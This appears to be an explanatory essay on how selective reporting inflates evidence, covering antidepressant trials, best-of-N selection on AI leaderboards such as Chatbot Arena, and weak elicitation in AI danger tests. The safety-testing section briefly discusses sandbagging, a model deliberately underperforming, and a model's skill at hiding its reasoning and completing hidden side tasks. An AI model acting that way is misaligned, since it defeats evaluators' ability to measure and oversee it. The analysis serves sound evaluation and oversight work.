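The omission is partly defensible, because both successful trials used 40 mg a day and three of the five failures tested only doses of 20 mg or less. A doctor prescribing 40 mg might reasonably care less about those three. But the other two failed trials included doses above 20 mg, and a doctor could not have judged how relevant any of the five was without knowing it existed.

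### Changing the main outcome

A trial usually measures many things, such as scores on several depression scales, sleep, anxiety and the number of patients who recover. Researchers name one of them in advance as the primary outcome, because a useless drug that gets enough chances will seem to help with something. At the usual 5% level of significance, a useless drug has a 2.5% chance of appearing significantly better than the placebo on any one outcome. (The other 2.5% is the chance of appearing significantly worse.) With ten unrelated outcomes, the chance of at least one favourable result is

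1 − 0.975¹⁰ = 22%

Outcome switching means looking at all the results and then presenting the best one as the main finding. With ten outcomes, this would raise a company's chance of reporting a success from 2.5% to 22% if the outcomes were independent. Real outcomes overlap, since people who sleep better are often less anxious, so the true chance would be lower but still well above 2.5%.

Turner and colleagues looked for changed outcomes by comparing the first result in each journal article with the primary result in the FDA's files. The first result matters because busy doctors often read little beyond the abstract and the opening results. The comparison also catches changes in how researchers analyse an outcome, which can have the same effect as changing the outcome itself.

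Both flattering reports in the newer group involved desvenlafaxine. The drug had not significantly outperformed placebo in two trials, one in Europe and one in the US. The company's researchers combined the two trials in one article instead of publishing each separately, and reported a significant benefit.

Combining trials makes a small effect easier to detect, but that was not enough to explain the change. When Turner and colleagues combined the two primary results from the FDA's files, the effect size was 0.10 (95% confidence interval −0.08 to 0.28), which was still not significant. The article also used a different method for patients who dropped out. The original plan carried each dropout's last score forward to the end of the trial, whereas the article used a statistical model that estimates missing scores from all patients' scores over time. The article did include the two disappointing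 individual results, but they began on the fifth page of the results section and did not appear in the abstract.

Many statisticians prefer the model to carrying old scores forward, so the researchers could have defended it as the better method. Their case would have been much stronger if they had chosen it before seeing the data or reported both analyses in the abstract. A reader who knows only that the method is respectable cannot tell whether the researchers would have used it if the original one had given a significant result.

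### Whether reporting has improved

The newer antidepressant trials have a better reporting record than the older ones. The figures below come from the 2022 paper, whose count of the older trials differs slightly from the one published in 2008.

| | Older drugs | Newer drugs |
|---|---|---|
| Drugs | 12 | 4 |
| Trials | 74 | 30 |
| Trials that were not positive and that journals reported as such | 4 of 37 (11%) | 7 of 15 (47%) |
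| Effect size in FDA files | 0.31 | 0.24 |
| Effect size in journals | 0.41 | 0.29 |
| Inflation | 0.10 | 0.05 |

The inflation halved in absolute terms and fell from about a third to about a fifth of the effect in the FDA's files. All the remaining inflation came from vilazodone and desvenlafaxine. For the two newest drugs, levomilnacipran and vortioxetine, journals reported every trial in agreement with the FDA, including five that were not positive.

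Because there were only four newer drugs, a different decision by one company could have changed these results a lot. The size of the inflation also depends on which doses are included. When Turner and colleagues included only doses that the FDA had unambiguously approved, both effect sizes rose to 0.33 and the inflation disappeared. This is only weak reassurance, because the FDA approves the doses that did well in trials, so leaving out the other doses removes many of the failures that the journals had left out.

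New rules probably account for some of the improvement. The US opened a public registry of clinical trials in 2000, and leading medical journals announced in 2004 that they would publish only trials registered in advance. A 2007 law made registration compulsory for many trials. A public record makes it harder to hide a trial or to change its main outcome later.

The newer trials fit this explanation. In Turner and colleagues' table, 22 trials have a registry number and 8 do not. All 22 reached a journal in some form, but only 2 of the other 8 did. Among trials that were not positive, the published account agreed with the FDA's for 6 of the 8 with a registry number and 1 of the 7 without. This is suggestive, but five of those seven were the unpublished vilazodone trials, and a company that intends to publish a trial has more reason to register it.

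Turner and colleagues think it reasonable to conclude that the new rules played a major role, but add that lawsuits and bad publicity might have produced much of the improvement anyway. Enforcement had been weak. By the time they wrote, companies and universities had built up more than $5 billion in potential fines under the 2007 law, and the government had not collected them.

### Why the best of many scores is too high

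AI developers do not have to give a regulator every test result, and they can test a new version of a model far more cheaply than a drug company can run a trial. Before a release, they often choose among many candidate versions. Picking the one with the highest score is sensible, but publishing that same score as a measure of how good the version is creates a problem.

Suppose a developer tests N versions that are all equally good. Each score is the true quality, q, plus an error that depends on luck. The errors average zero and follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Any single score is therefore as likely to be too low as too high. But the top score is below q + x only if all N scores are, so

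P(top score below q + x) = Φ(x ÷ σ)ᴺ

where Φ(z) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below z standard deviations above its average. Setting x to zero gives the chance that the top score does not overstate the product's quality. This is one half multiplied by itself N times, which is 1 in 4 for two versions and about 1 in 134 million for 27.

The same distribution gives an average top score of q + m × σ, where m depends only on N. The last column of the table shows the average overstatement when the measurement error, σ, is 10 points.

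| Versions tested | m | Average overstatement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 points |
| 2 | 0.56 | 6 points |
| 5 | 1.16 | 12 points |
| 10 | 1.54 | 15 points |
| 27 | 2.00 | 20 points |
| 100 | 2.51 | 25 points |

If a developer tests 27 identical versions and publishes only the highest score, that score will be about 20 points too high on average. Most of the excess comes from the first few versions, and testing 100 versions instead of 27 adds only another 5 points.

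Hidden versions also make it easier for a poor product to pass a test. Suppose a good product passes 99% of the time and a poor one 10% of the time, so a pass has a likelihood ratio of 9.9. If a developer tests 27 poor versions and the results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.9²⁷, or 94%. With 27 good versions, at least one is practically certain to pass. The likelihood ratio for at least one pass is therefore only about 1.06, and a reader who doesn't know about the other 26 versions will take the pass much too seriously.

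#### When the versions share their luck

The calculation assumes that every version's error is independent, which is often wrong. On a fixed benchmark, all the versions answer the same questions, so a set that happens to suit one of them probably suits the others. Selection cannot exploit luck that they all share. If the correlation between any two versions' errors is ρ, the part that each version has to itself has a standard deviation of σ × √(1 − ρ), and the average overstatement becomes

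m × σ × √(1 − ρ)

With 27 versions and a measurement error of 10 points, the overstatement falls from 20 points to about 15 if the correlation is 0.46, and to about 6 if it is 0.92.

In *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, Yang and Chen (2026) estimated both correlations from one small family of models. The correlation was 0.46 when they treated the benchmarks' choice of individual questions as random, and 0.92 when they treated one benchmark's choice of subjects as random. Since outsiders can't see the hidden versions or know how many there were, Yang and Chen ask how many a developer could have tested with its published lead still statistically significant. For example, a lead might remain significant if the developer had tested up to 17 versions with a correlation of at least 0.56, but not if it had tested 27. In their illustrations, 27 related versions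 distort a comparison about as much as 5 to 19 independent ones would.

They also compared each model on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of downloadable models, with the one just below it. Of the 394 leads, 391 were too small to be statistically significant even if the developer had tested only one version, so ordinary measurement error is enough to make the order of most neighbours doubtful. Hidden selection matters for the other three. The lead of one model near the top would no longer be significant if its developer had tested as few as three versions.

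Developers can also use each score to decide what to try next, which Yang and Chen's method does not cover. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) addresses the overstatement this causes, which statisticians call the winner's curse.

### Private tests on Chatbot Arena

The best-known dispute about best-of-N selection concerns Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors type a prompt, receive answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into a score for each model. A model with a 20-point lead over another should win about 53% of the votes between them, and one with a 100-point lead about 64%. Willison (2025) wrote in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena* that people were judging billions of dollars of investment by these scores.

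The organisation behind the site, LMArena (now called Arena), let developers test unreleased models under code names. Developers saw the results privately and did not have to publish them. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) collected thousands of the site's contests between January and March 2025 and asked each anonymous model who had made it. They counted 27 private versions from Meta before it released its Llama 4 models, and 10 from Google. They found another 16 from Meta on a separate leaderboard for models that handle images.

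The count is approximate, because a model's answer about its own origin can be wrong. Some models that gave their name as ChatGPT belonged to an LMArena project. Singh and colleagues also could not see the private scores, so they could not show that Meta had released its highest-scoring version. The conference abstract of *The Leaderboard Illusion* does not name Meta, but adds that the developer with 27 private versions then released a model that ranked second.

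#### Two scores for one model

Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of Aya Vision 8B, a model from the AI company Cohere, to see how much a developer could gain from luck. One scored 1052 and the other 1069, and four other models ranked between them.

LMArena objected, correctly, that the confidence intervals overlapped, so the scores were consistent with equal quality. Each score had a margin of roughly 20 points either way, which corresponds to a standard error of about 10. Two identical models would typically differ by about 12 points, so a gap of 17 is unremarkable. But the experiment was meant to show that a developer could publish 1069 and withdraw 1052. Best-of-N selection exploits chance differences like this one.

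Singh and colleagues also entered two different versions of a larger Aya model, which scored 1097 and 1059. The 38-point gap is larger than luck would usually produce, so the higher-scoring version was probably better at winning votes.

#### How large the gain might be

Singh and colleagues simulated the gain from testing many versions that differ in quality, but the second version of their paper gives two inconsistent results. A summary box gives a gain of about 100 points from 10 versions, while the main text and an appendix give about 50 points from 20. Testing more versions cannot reduce the gain if everything else stays the same, so the two figures cannot both be right for the same simulation. The appendix's formula supports the smaller figure, because it gives about 51 points for 20 versions if their true quality has a standard deviation of 20 points, as in the appendix's example. The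 figure of 100 may be left over from an earlier draft, since LMArena was already disputing a gain of that size. The conference abstract gives no figure for the gain.

LMArena replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the simulated gain depended entirely on how much variation the researchers assumed between versions, which they had chosen arbitrarily. LMArena's own simulation gave a gain of around 11 points for 50 tests with 3,000 votes each.

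The two sides disagree less than they seem to. LMArena's figure is for identical versions, where any gain is luck. For that case, the appendix by Singh and colleagues gives a gain of about 18 points, but their formula uses an approximation that overestimates it. Using the exact value of m for 50 versions (2.25) lowers the gain to about 14. Both sides therefore agree that luck alone can add roughly 10 to 20 points, and they disagree mainly about versions that differ in quality.

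#### Who had access, and who had a stake

Singh and colleagues also accused LMArena of offering private testing to a few favoured companies. They found no private models from academic laboratories, and suggested that only some developers knew they could test several versions. LMArena replied that its policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could submit as many versions as LMArena's systems could handle. It also pointed out that it had helped Cohere evaluate nine unreleased models in 2025, two to three times as many as OpenAI or xAI. But it promised to state explicitly that every developer could test several versions, which suggests that the earlier policy was unclear about this.

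Both sides had an interest in the outcome. The lead researchers worked for Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard, and they began the study after noticing that one of them appeared in fewer contests than its rivals. They disclosed this, and their co-authors included researchers from Princeton, Stanford and other universities. LMArena depends on developers and the public trusting its scores. *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026) reported that LMArena's paid evaluation service had reached $100 million in annualised revenue.

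#### Whether fresh votes remove the bias

LMArena's strongest argument is that voting continues after a model's release. If a version came top partly through luck, that luck shouldn't persist in new votes, so its score should drift back towards its true level. The technical note *Feedback on Figure 7* also distinguishes luck from real differences between versions, and argues that helping developers find their best version is part of a benchmark's purpose.

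Suppose Meta's 27 versions had true scores with a standard deviation of 20 points, and each received 3,000 votes, which gives a measurement error of about 6.3 points. Together these give a standard deviation of about 21, so the top score would be about 42 points above the average version's true score. Luck would account for about 9% of that gain, or 4 points, because measurement error makes up about 9% of the total variance. The other 38 points would be a real advantage in winning votes. No number of fresh votes would remove that advantage, and it should remain if the score is supposed to describe the released version.

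If the 27 versions were identical, the whole gain, about 13 points, would be luck. How quickly this bias disappeared would depend on how the site used the old votes. If it scored the model only on votes cast after release, the bias would disappear at once, leaving only ordinary error. If it combined 3,000 old votes with 2,000 new ones and weighted every vote equally, three-fifths of the bias, or about 8 points, would remain.

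In 2025, LMArena promised that if a developer had tested more than ten versions of a model at once, the model's score would be labelled "provisional" until it had 2,000 fresh votes. Its newer policy, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), calls such scores "preliminary" until the model has enough fresh votes, without giving a number. Developers can still test several versions and receive the results privately. Singh and colleagues had recommended requiring developers to publish the scores of the versions they withdraw, but the policy does not require this.

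Fresh votes therefore eventually remove most of the luck from a score, but a developer announces its score on the day of release, when it is least reliable. Even after more votes, the leaderboard is not a fair guide to which company builds the best models if one company entered the best of 27 versions and another entered its only one. A version that is better at winning votes also may not be better at anything else. The Decoder quoted LMArena's view that if testing helps models satisfy millions of people's preferences, "that's a positive thing". That is true for a chatbot whose users want what the voters want, but a company looking for a model to check contracts may care very little about which answers voters found more pleasant.

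### Llama 4

When Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, it advertised a high Arena score for its Maverick model. The score belonged to an experimental chat version, not the version people could download. Meta's announcement used the word "experimental", but a reader could easily have missed it.

The following week, LMArena said that Meta should have made it clearer that the tested model was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025). LMArena released more than 2,000 of the contests for people to inspect, changed its policy and added the public version to the leaderboard. TechCrunch reported that the public version ranked below several rivals that were months old.

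This differs from ordinary best-of-N selection, because Meta did not release the version whose score it advertised. Fresh votes could not have corrected the problem, because they would have made the experimental version's score more precise, while people who downloaded Maverick got a different version. Arena now requires a developer that wants a score before a model is public to confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release.

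Some people also accused Meta of training Llama 4 on benchmark questions. Ahmad Al-Dahle, who led the company's work on generative AI, denied it and said Meta would never do that. In January 2026, Yann LeCun, who had recently left as Meta's chief AI scientist, told the Financial Times that the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks.

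Both statements can be true, because a company can choose a different model for each benchmark without training any of them on the questions. Suppose one version scores 80 on programming and 60 on conversation, and another scores the reverse. A table that takes the better score in each row shows 80 for both, but neither version achieves that. LeCun was well placed to know what had happened, but he had not led the Llama team and spoke after leaving the company. His remark also does not identify which version produced each published score. LMArena's statement is firmer evidence, though it covers only the Arena score.

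### Choosing which benchmarks to mention

A drug trial has a primary outcome, so an outsider with the original plan can see whether the company changed it. Announcements of AI models usually have no equivalent, so a developer can run a hundred benchmarks and report only the twelve best results without contradicting any earlier commitment.

*Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* (Baack, Buschek and Bohacek, 2026) records the benchmarks that 11 major developers highlighted when they announced 139 models in 2025. Of the 231 different benchmarks, 63.2% were used by only one developer, and 38.5% appeared in just one release. A few, including GPQA Diamond and the 2025 AIME, were widely used. Developers also described the same benchmark as a test of different abilities.

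Reporting only successes makes announcements a poor basis for comparing models. If one developer reports a score on a benchmark and its rivals do not, a buyer cannot tell from the announcements whether the score is good for a current model. To find out, the buyer can look for an independent test or run one.

It does not follow that the developers hid bad results. Imagine two developers choosing from the same 40 benchmarks. If they are equally good, each might win on 20 and publish only those. Every benchmark in their announcements would then appear in only one of them, and both companies would seem to be ahead. But suppose instead that each picks 20 benchmarks at random before running any tests. On average they would have 10 in common and 10 each that the other did not use, so 20 of the 30 benchmarks in their announcements, or 67%, would appear in only one. That is close to the 63.2% in the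 real data, although neither developer has hidden anything. (With 11 developers the arithmetic is different, but the ambiguity is the same.)

Real developers also have better reasons than chance for choosing different benchmarks. A company selling a programming assistant will highlight programming tests, and one that has just built a new benchmark will use it. Baack and colleagues think the highlighted benchmarks are probably a curated subset of those the developers ran, which seems very likely. But they studied only announcements, not system cards, where developers may have published less flattering results.

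Showing that a developer had dropped bad results would require a record of every benchmark it ran and every score, similar to the FDA's files. Without such a record, the most useful clue is a benchmark that the developer highlighted for one model and omitted for the next. The omission can still have an innocent explanation. OpenAI, for example, dropped SWE-bench Verified because of contamination and faulty problems.

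## Safety tests in which a low score looks good

A developer running an ordinary benchmark has an incentive to help its model do well. The incentive reverses when the test measures whether the model can do something dangerous, such as help someone make a biological weapon or break into a company's network. A low score then supports the claim that the model is safe to release, and testers who make little effort will probably get one.

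A model's test score depends heavily on elicitation, the work of drawing out its abilities with better prompts, tools, more time or retraining. The elicitation gap is the difference between the ability a test shows and the ability that someone with more skill, money or patience could draw out of the same model. Nobody can measure this gap exactly, because nobody knows what the best possible effort would have achieved, so a score is closer to a lower bound than to an estimate. Samadi (2026) points out in *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims* that OpenAI gave this warning about its danger tests of o1, saying that further prompting, training or longer runs might reveal more ability.

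How much a low score should reassure a reader depends heavily on how hard the testers tried to draw out dangerous abilities. Suppose testers who try hard get a low score from 95% of harmless models and 5% of dangerous ones. The likelihood ratio is 19, so a reader who began at 50% should become 95% confident that the model is harmless. Testers who barely try might get a low score from 99% of harmless models and 80% of dangerous ones. The ratio is then about 1.2, and the same reader should move only to 55%. A high score after so little effort would still be alarming.

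### Choices that lower the score

Allowing fewer attempts makes a model look safer on these tests, whereas on other benchmarks it makes a model look less capable. If a model has a 2% chance of getting a difficult step right, testers who allow five attempts will see a success only about 10% of the time. An attacker who makes 200 independent attempts will succeed at least once about 98% of the time. Repeated attempts help a hacker, who sees at once whether a break-in has worked, more than someone who might need weeks in a laboratory to check each answer about a pathogen.

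Testers can also leave out help that an attacker would have, such as web search or specialist software. If anyone can download a model, an attacker can retrain it, which is why OpenAI retrained its gpt-oss models before releasing them. Retraining matters less for a model that runs only on the developer's computers, unless somebody steals it.

Refusals are easy to mistake for inability. Suppose a model refuses 60 of 100 dangerous tasks and completes 30 of the other 40. Counting refusals as failures gives a score of 30%, but the model might have been able to complete anywhere from 30% to 90% of the tasks. Testers can narrow that range by using a "helpful-only" version of the model, which the developer has not trained to refuse. Counting refusals as failures is right when the question is how well the safeguards work, because a refusal stops a user who can't get round it.

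A short time limit can hide abilities that appear only in long projects. A weapons programme might take months, while many tests last a few hours. Tasks can also differ from the real threat in other ways, which can make a model look either safer or more dangerous than it is. A model can fail a test of obscure facts and still be very good at finding mistakes in someone's plan, or do well on written questions and be of little use at a laboratory bench.

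The model itself might even underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Anthropic reported that its monitoring of Claude Mythos 5.1 found no sandbagging. But it also found that the model was among the most capable it had tested at controlling what its written reasoning shows and at completing hidden side tasks, so the monitoring result is a little less reassuring than it would be for a model worse at both.

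### Choices that soften the result

Interpreting a score requires a threshold, the result at which the developer has agreed to treat the model as dangerous. A developer that chooses the threshold after seeing the score can always set it just above that score. It has the same freedom if it never states a threshold, or if it decides afterwards that the test was unreliable.

Anthropic's test of whether Mythos 5.1 could run online influence campaigns shows how hard such decisions are to judge. The helpful-only version scored within the range that Anthropic associates with the second tier of its threshold for harmful manipulation. The company classified the result as inconclusive, saying that the test appeared saturated (scores were too close to the maximum to be informative) and that the targets of the persuasion were simulated. Both are good reasons for doubt, but Anthropic knew before it ran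 the test that the targets were simulated, and that limitation would have applied equally to a low score.

A threshold can also be set so high that a worrying model stays below it. In one of Anthropic's biological tests, a model must design DNA fragments that would get past screening by companies that make DNA to order. It reaches even the "low concern" level only if it meets all five criteria for all ten pathogens, so a model that succeeded on nine would not qualify. Mythos 5.1 succeeded on one, so the high threshold made no difference this time. Anthropic plans to drop the test anyway, because its automatic scoring can reject valid designs and accept useless ones.

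Dropping a test can make sense when every new model passes it, but the replacement may be harder for outsiders to check. Recent Claude models beat the best human scores on many of Anthropic's automated tests of AI research ability. The company no longer gives those tests much weight and did not run them on Mythos 5.1. Instead, it relied partly on its staff's experience that the model was not close to replacing them, and partly on internal measures of how fast its research was going. It has redacted many of those measures.

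Developers can also change their thresholds openly. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists updated thresholds for both automated AI research and new biological and chemical weapons. A revision may be an improvement, since an early threshold can turn out to measure the wrong thing, but readers should compare the old and new wording before comparing the verdicts. The company's February 2026 policy also puts less emphasis on yes-or-no thresholds and more on overall judgments of risk, according to *Section 2*, an online summary of part of an Anthropic system card.

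Weak testing is much less attractive under a rule that requires stronger protections unless the developer can rule out that a model has crossed a weapons threshold. Samadi describes how Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections because it could not rule this out, although it had not established that the model had crossed the threshold. Under such a rule, a developer that tests half-heartedly should still have to add the protections, because a poor test cannot rule out much.

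### Biological tests of Claude Mythos 5.1

Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Mythos 5.1 is detailed enough for a reader to follow the reasoning from test to conclusion. The company uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it could significantly help people with basic technical training make known weapons. It reaches CB-2 if it could replace the rare experts a well-funded team would otherwise need to develop a new weapon.

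Anthropic stated bars for its automated tests. The first three in the table concern known weapons and the other two concern new ones.

| Test | Bar | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Two long virology planning tasks | Above 0.80 | 0.81 and 0.87 |
| Virology questions with images | Experts' average of 0.221 | 0.58 |
| Getting past DNA screening | 10 of 10 pathogens | 1 of 10 |
| Predicting and designing RNA sequences | Better than three-quarters of 57 human participants | Above the bar for both |
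| Predicting which altered virus shells will assemble | Better than basic use of a specialist protein model | Above the bar |

The testers made a serious effort, giving the model eight attempts in each set-up on both of the last two tests. The RNA test allowed two hours of tool use and a million tokens (the words and parts of words that a model reads and writes) per attempt, and the virus shell test allowed 24 hours and two million. The sequences were unpublished, so the model could not have memorised the answers. For tests on which the final model tended to refuse, Anthropic used an earlier helpful-only version. Even that version occasionally refused or underperformed, but the company thought this made no significant difference to its conclusions.

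Mythos 5.1 passed four of the five bars in the table, including both that concern new weapons, but Anthropic concluded that it had not crossed CB-2. That conclusion is consistent with the bars because the company describes the last two tests as early indicators. They measure abilities that a dangerous model would need but that would not be enough on their own, so no score on them could have settled the question. Anthropic's conclusion depended mainly on what people found when they worked with the model.

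Experts tried to plan catastrophic attacks with the model's help and rated its usefulness from 0 to 4, where 4 means insights comparable to a world-leading expert's. The biologists' median rating was 2. Two of the three chemists considered the model comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, and the third gave it 0. Nobody gave it a 4. Reviewers said it rarely had new ideas, presented overoptimistic plans and sometimes offered guesses as firm quantities. The chemists' disagreement suggests that results can depend heavily on who is asking. Junior scientists on Anthropic's staff found that they needed their own expertise to get useful answers from the model.

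A separate exercise came closer to the definition of CB-2. Five biologists, each paired with a specialist in using language models, had 16 hours to plan how to protect crops from an engineered fungus. Two teams had an expert in plant disease and three had a general microbiologist. The teams with plant experts scored slightly higher overall, but graders could not reliably tell the two groups' plans apart, and the best general team beat one of the expert teams on every measure. Anthropic agreed with the organisers that the model had largely closed the gap in expertise for this problem, but did not conclude that it could replace a world-leading specialist in weapons work, which is a different and probably harder task. All the teams had the model, so the exercise could not measure how much they would have achieved without it.

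Anthropic also disclosed that it suspects the helpful-only version used in the expert sessions showed some of the disqualifying faults more strongly than the final model does. It said that similar faults were easy to find in the final model, and that this possible difference reduced its confidence only modestly. This is plausible, but readers cannot check it because the card does not compare how the two versions performed in the expert sessions.

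The verdict made less difference in practice because Anthropic applied expanded biological safeguards to Mythos 5.1 anyway. It had done the same with the previous model, Mythos 5. *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* argues from that case that many decisions fall in the grey area below a threshold, and proposes that developers define warning levels there too.

### What critics made of the tests

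*Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, published on the forum LessWrong, agrees that the model probably did not cross CB-2 but criticises the evidence, pointing out that the verdict relied heavily on a small number of experts, possibly fewer than ten. This criticism is fair, since one unusual opinion among three chemists is a third of the sample.

The review also suggests that the RNA test did not bring out the model's full ability. It estimates that the human participants had 2 to 10 times the resources of the model, based on a price of $50 per million tokens and specialist pay of $150 to $250 an hour. But at those prices, two to three hours of human work costs 6 to 15 times as much as a million tokens, although this leaves out the cost of the model's hardware. Matching the costs would still not make the test realistic, because a well-funded weapons team could spend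 far more than either amount.

Anthropic's own results give some support to the suspicion that the original budget lowered the model's score. In a second version of the RNA test, with a 24-hour limit, two million tokens and eight graded reports from an earlier model's attempts, Mythos 5.1 improved on every measure. The earlier reports may have helped more than the extra time, so the comparison does not show how much the original budget lowered the score. A higher score also might not have changed the verdict, since the model had already passed the first bar and the company did not treat the test as decisive.

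The review's most serious objection is that Anthropic disclosed no outside assessment of its biological conclusion, although it had arranged outside reviews for other risks. Outsiders did contribute to the tests. For example, the biotechnology company Dyno Therapeutics graded the RNA designs, and independent experts graded the crop exercise. But grading a test is a narrower task than judging whether all the evidence, including the unpublished part, supports the conclusion.

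In November 2026 Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 and again decided that the model fell short of CB-2. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) agreed, but asked what higher number would have triggered the threshold. The card he quotes reports several results for which such a number could have been set. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for the company's Opus 5.5. In one scenario, 13 of the 16 participants said they could not have finished within the 16 hours without the model, and in another 14 of 16 said the same. No plan scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

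Sixteen hours is two working days, so the graders' figure implies that the model made the teams roughly seven or eight times as fast. That sounds close to replacing an expert, but the feasibility score does not. Anthropic had not said beforehand which number mattered or how high it had to be, so readers cannot apply a rule themselves and have to trust the company's weighing of the evidence, which Mowshowitz called "a function of vibes". He added that this approach usually leads to good decisions, but doubted that it would detect a sudden jump in ability in advance.

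He did reject another Anthropic verdict, that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the threshold for automating research. METR had just estimated that AI was speeding up AI research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. In its September card, Anthropic had said it was looking for a sustained doubling. If the two figures measure the same thing, METR's central estimate is just below the threshold and its upper estimate is well above it. When a developer states its threshold, readers can follow this kind of disagreement, even if the threshold does not settle it.

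A threshold for danger may be especially hard to set in biology. SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* argues that biological abilities are harder to observe and measure than hacking abilities, which had a better-defined threshold. Testers can see whether a model has broken into a computer, but they cannot responsibly build a new pathogen to find out whether the model's design works.

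### A trial that could have embarrassed either side

Testers can safely measure how much AI helps people with ordinary laboratory work. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (2026) randomly divided 153 novices into two groups, one that could use AI models from mid-2025 and one that had to rely on the internet. Both groups worked in a real laboratory on tasks that together resembled the work needed to produce a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers registered their plan in advance.

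If the AI group had done much better, developers would have struggled to keep saying that their models gave novices little practical help, and if the groups did equally well, people who had inferred danger from the models' high scores on written biology tests would have to explain the result. Both groups worked in the same laboratory on the same tasks, so the testers could not easily favour one side by putting in extra effort.

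Only 5.2% of the AI group (4 people) completed the core set of tasks, compared with 6.6% of the internet group (5 people), and the difference was not statistically significant. This is better evidence about novices than any written test, but it doesn't rule out a real effect. Because so few people finished, a rough 95% confidence interval runs from 9 percentage points worse with AI to 6 points better, and an improvement of 6 points would nearly double the internet group's success rate.

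The results on individual tasks hint at a modest benefit. The AI group had a higher success rate on four of the five tasks, including growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded compared with 55.3%, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. Across all the tasks combined, the researchers estimated that AI help made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The range for that estimate was 0.74 to 2.62, which rules out a tenfold improvement but not a doubling.

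The trial also tested models that are now well over a year old, and its participants may not have known how to get the best from them. Using such participants is partly a strength, because a real novice would have the same difficulty. But the trial cannot show how much a later model would help the same people, and it does not address CB-2, which concerns skilled teams trying to develop something new.

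### Reasons to report danger

Developers sometimes publish results that make their models look dangerous. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* describes how Anthropic limited access to Claude Mythos Preview to selected defenders in April 2026 because the model could find and exploit serious software flaws. Meta reported that its Muse Spark model had probably reached a high-risk level in chemistry and biology before the company added safeguards, according to Samadi. A developer that wanted only low scores would have had little reason to publish either finding.

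A high score on a danger test can also help sell a model. A model that is too dangerous for general release sounds extremely capable, and paying customers may want the same abilities. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) invites organisations working on cybersecurity or biomedical research to apply for the version with fewer safeguards. The company therefore has a commercial reason to show that its model is good at hacking or biology, as well as a reason to show that it is not too good. The commercial reason is probably stronger in cybersecurity, where defenders want to buy the ability to find flaws, than in weapons biology, where nobody can openly advertise the product. Danger tests may therefore not all be biased towards low scores.

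Even a developer that wants the highest possible score has to limit its testing, because thorough testing requires experts, laboratory time and computing power, often in the busy last weeks before a release. Anthropic said that getting the greatest scientific benefit from a model remains difficult and error-prone even for experienced researchers. Some of the best methods are also dangerous. A version of a model trained to help with weapons would be valuable to a thief, and a full account of the most effective prompts would save an attacker much of the work. Developers have good reasons to leave such details out of a public system card, but publishing the number of attempts, the time allowed and the threshold for concern would reveal very little that an attacker could use.

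## Reviewers chosen by the developer

A developer can make its results more convincing by asking outsiders to run or check the test and calling them independent. A reviewer can be independent in some ways but not others.

- Selection: who chose the reviewers, and did they already know each other?
- Payment: who paid them, and do they hope for more work from the developer?
- Expertise: do they know the field well enough to notice what a test leaves out?
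- Method: who wrote the test plan and the scoring rules?
- Access: what could the reviewers see and try, and for how long?
- Publication: who decides what the public reads, and who can edit or stop it?

The developer's choice of reviewers can weaken a review even if every reviewer is honest. Suppose all reviewers pass a good product 99% of the time, but strict ones pass a poor product 10% of the time and lenient ones 60%. A strict reviewer is then 9.9 times as likely to pass a good product as a poor one, but for a lenient reviewer this likelihood ratio is only 1.65. If the developer can also withhold a failed review and hire a second lenient reviewer, a poor product gets at least one pass 84% of the time (1 − 0.4²), assuming the two judge independently, and the ratio falls to about 1.2. The developer may have picked the lenient reviewers simply because they were pleasant to work with.

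### Clearview's panel

The members of Clearview's "Independent Review Panel" were Jonathan Lippman, a former chief judge of New York State, Nicholas Cassimatis, an AI entrepreneur and former academic, and Aaron Renn, an urban policy analyst. When Haskins and Mac asked them how they had become involved, Lippman said that Richard Schwartz, one of Clearview's founders, had introduced him to the company. He had known Schwartz since Schwartz ran a New York newspaper's editorial page. Cassimatis had met Ton-That, the chief executive, through a mutual friend. Renn did not reply, but he had been a senior fellow at the Manhattan Institute, the think tank where Ton-That and Schwartz met at an event.

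Lippman and Cassimatis both said that Clearview had not paid them. If so, they had no fee to protect, but the company's founders still had personal connections to the people judging its product. Being unpaid also doesn't establish any of the other four parts. A paid stranger who had the right knowledge and was free to decide how to run the review would have been more independent than an unpaid acquaintance who lacked both.

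None of the three had any apparent expertise in face recognition. Lippman assumed that the company had approached him for his experience in weighing evidence, and Cassimatis said it had chosen him for his expertise in AI. Cassimatis's biography in the report by Lippman and colleagues covers language processing, robotics and models of human thought. Their lack of expertise probably did little harm when they compared photographs, since a judge can tell whether two pictures show the same politician about as well as most people can. It mattered more in the design of the test, where a specialist would probably have noticed that every person the panel searched for was already in the gallery.

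It is also unclear how much of the test the panel designed. Lippman and colleagues wrote that the panel had used the ACLU's basic method, but Ton-That told Haskins and Mac that "we applied their test and methodology to our own technology". The panel's report describes automatic searches but does not identify who ran them.

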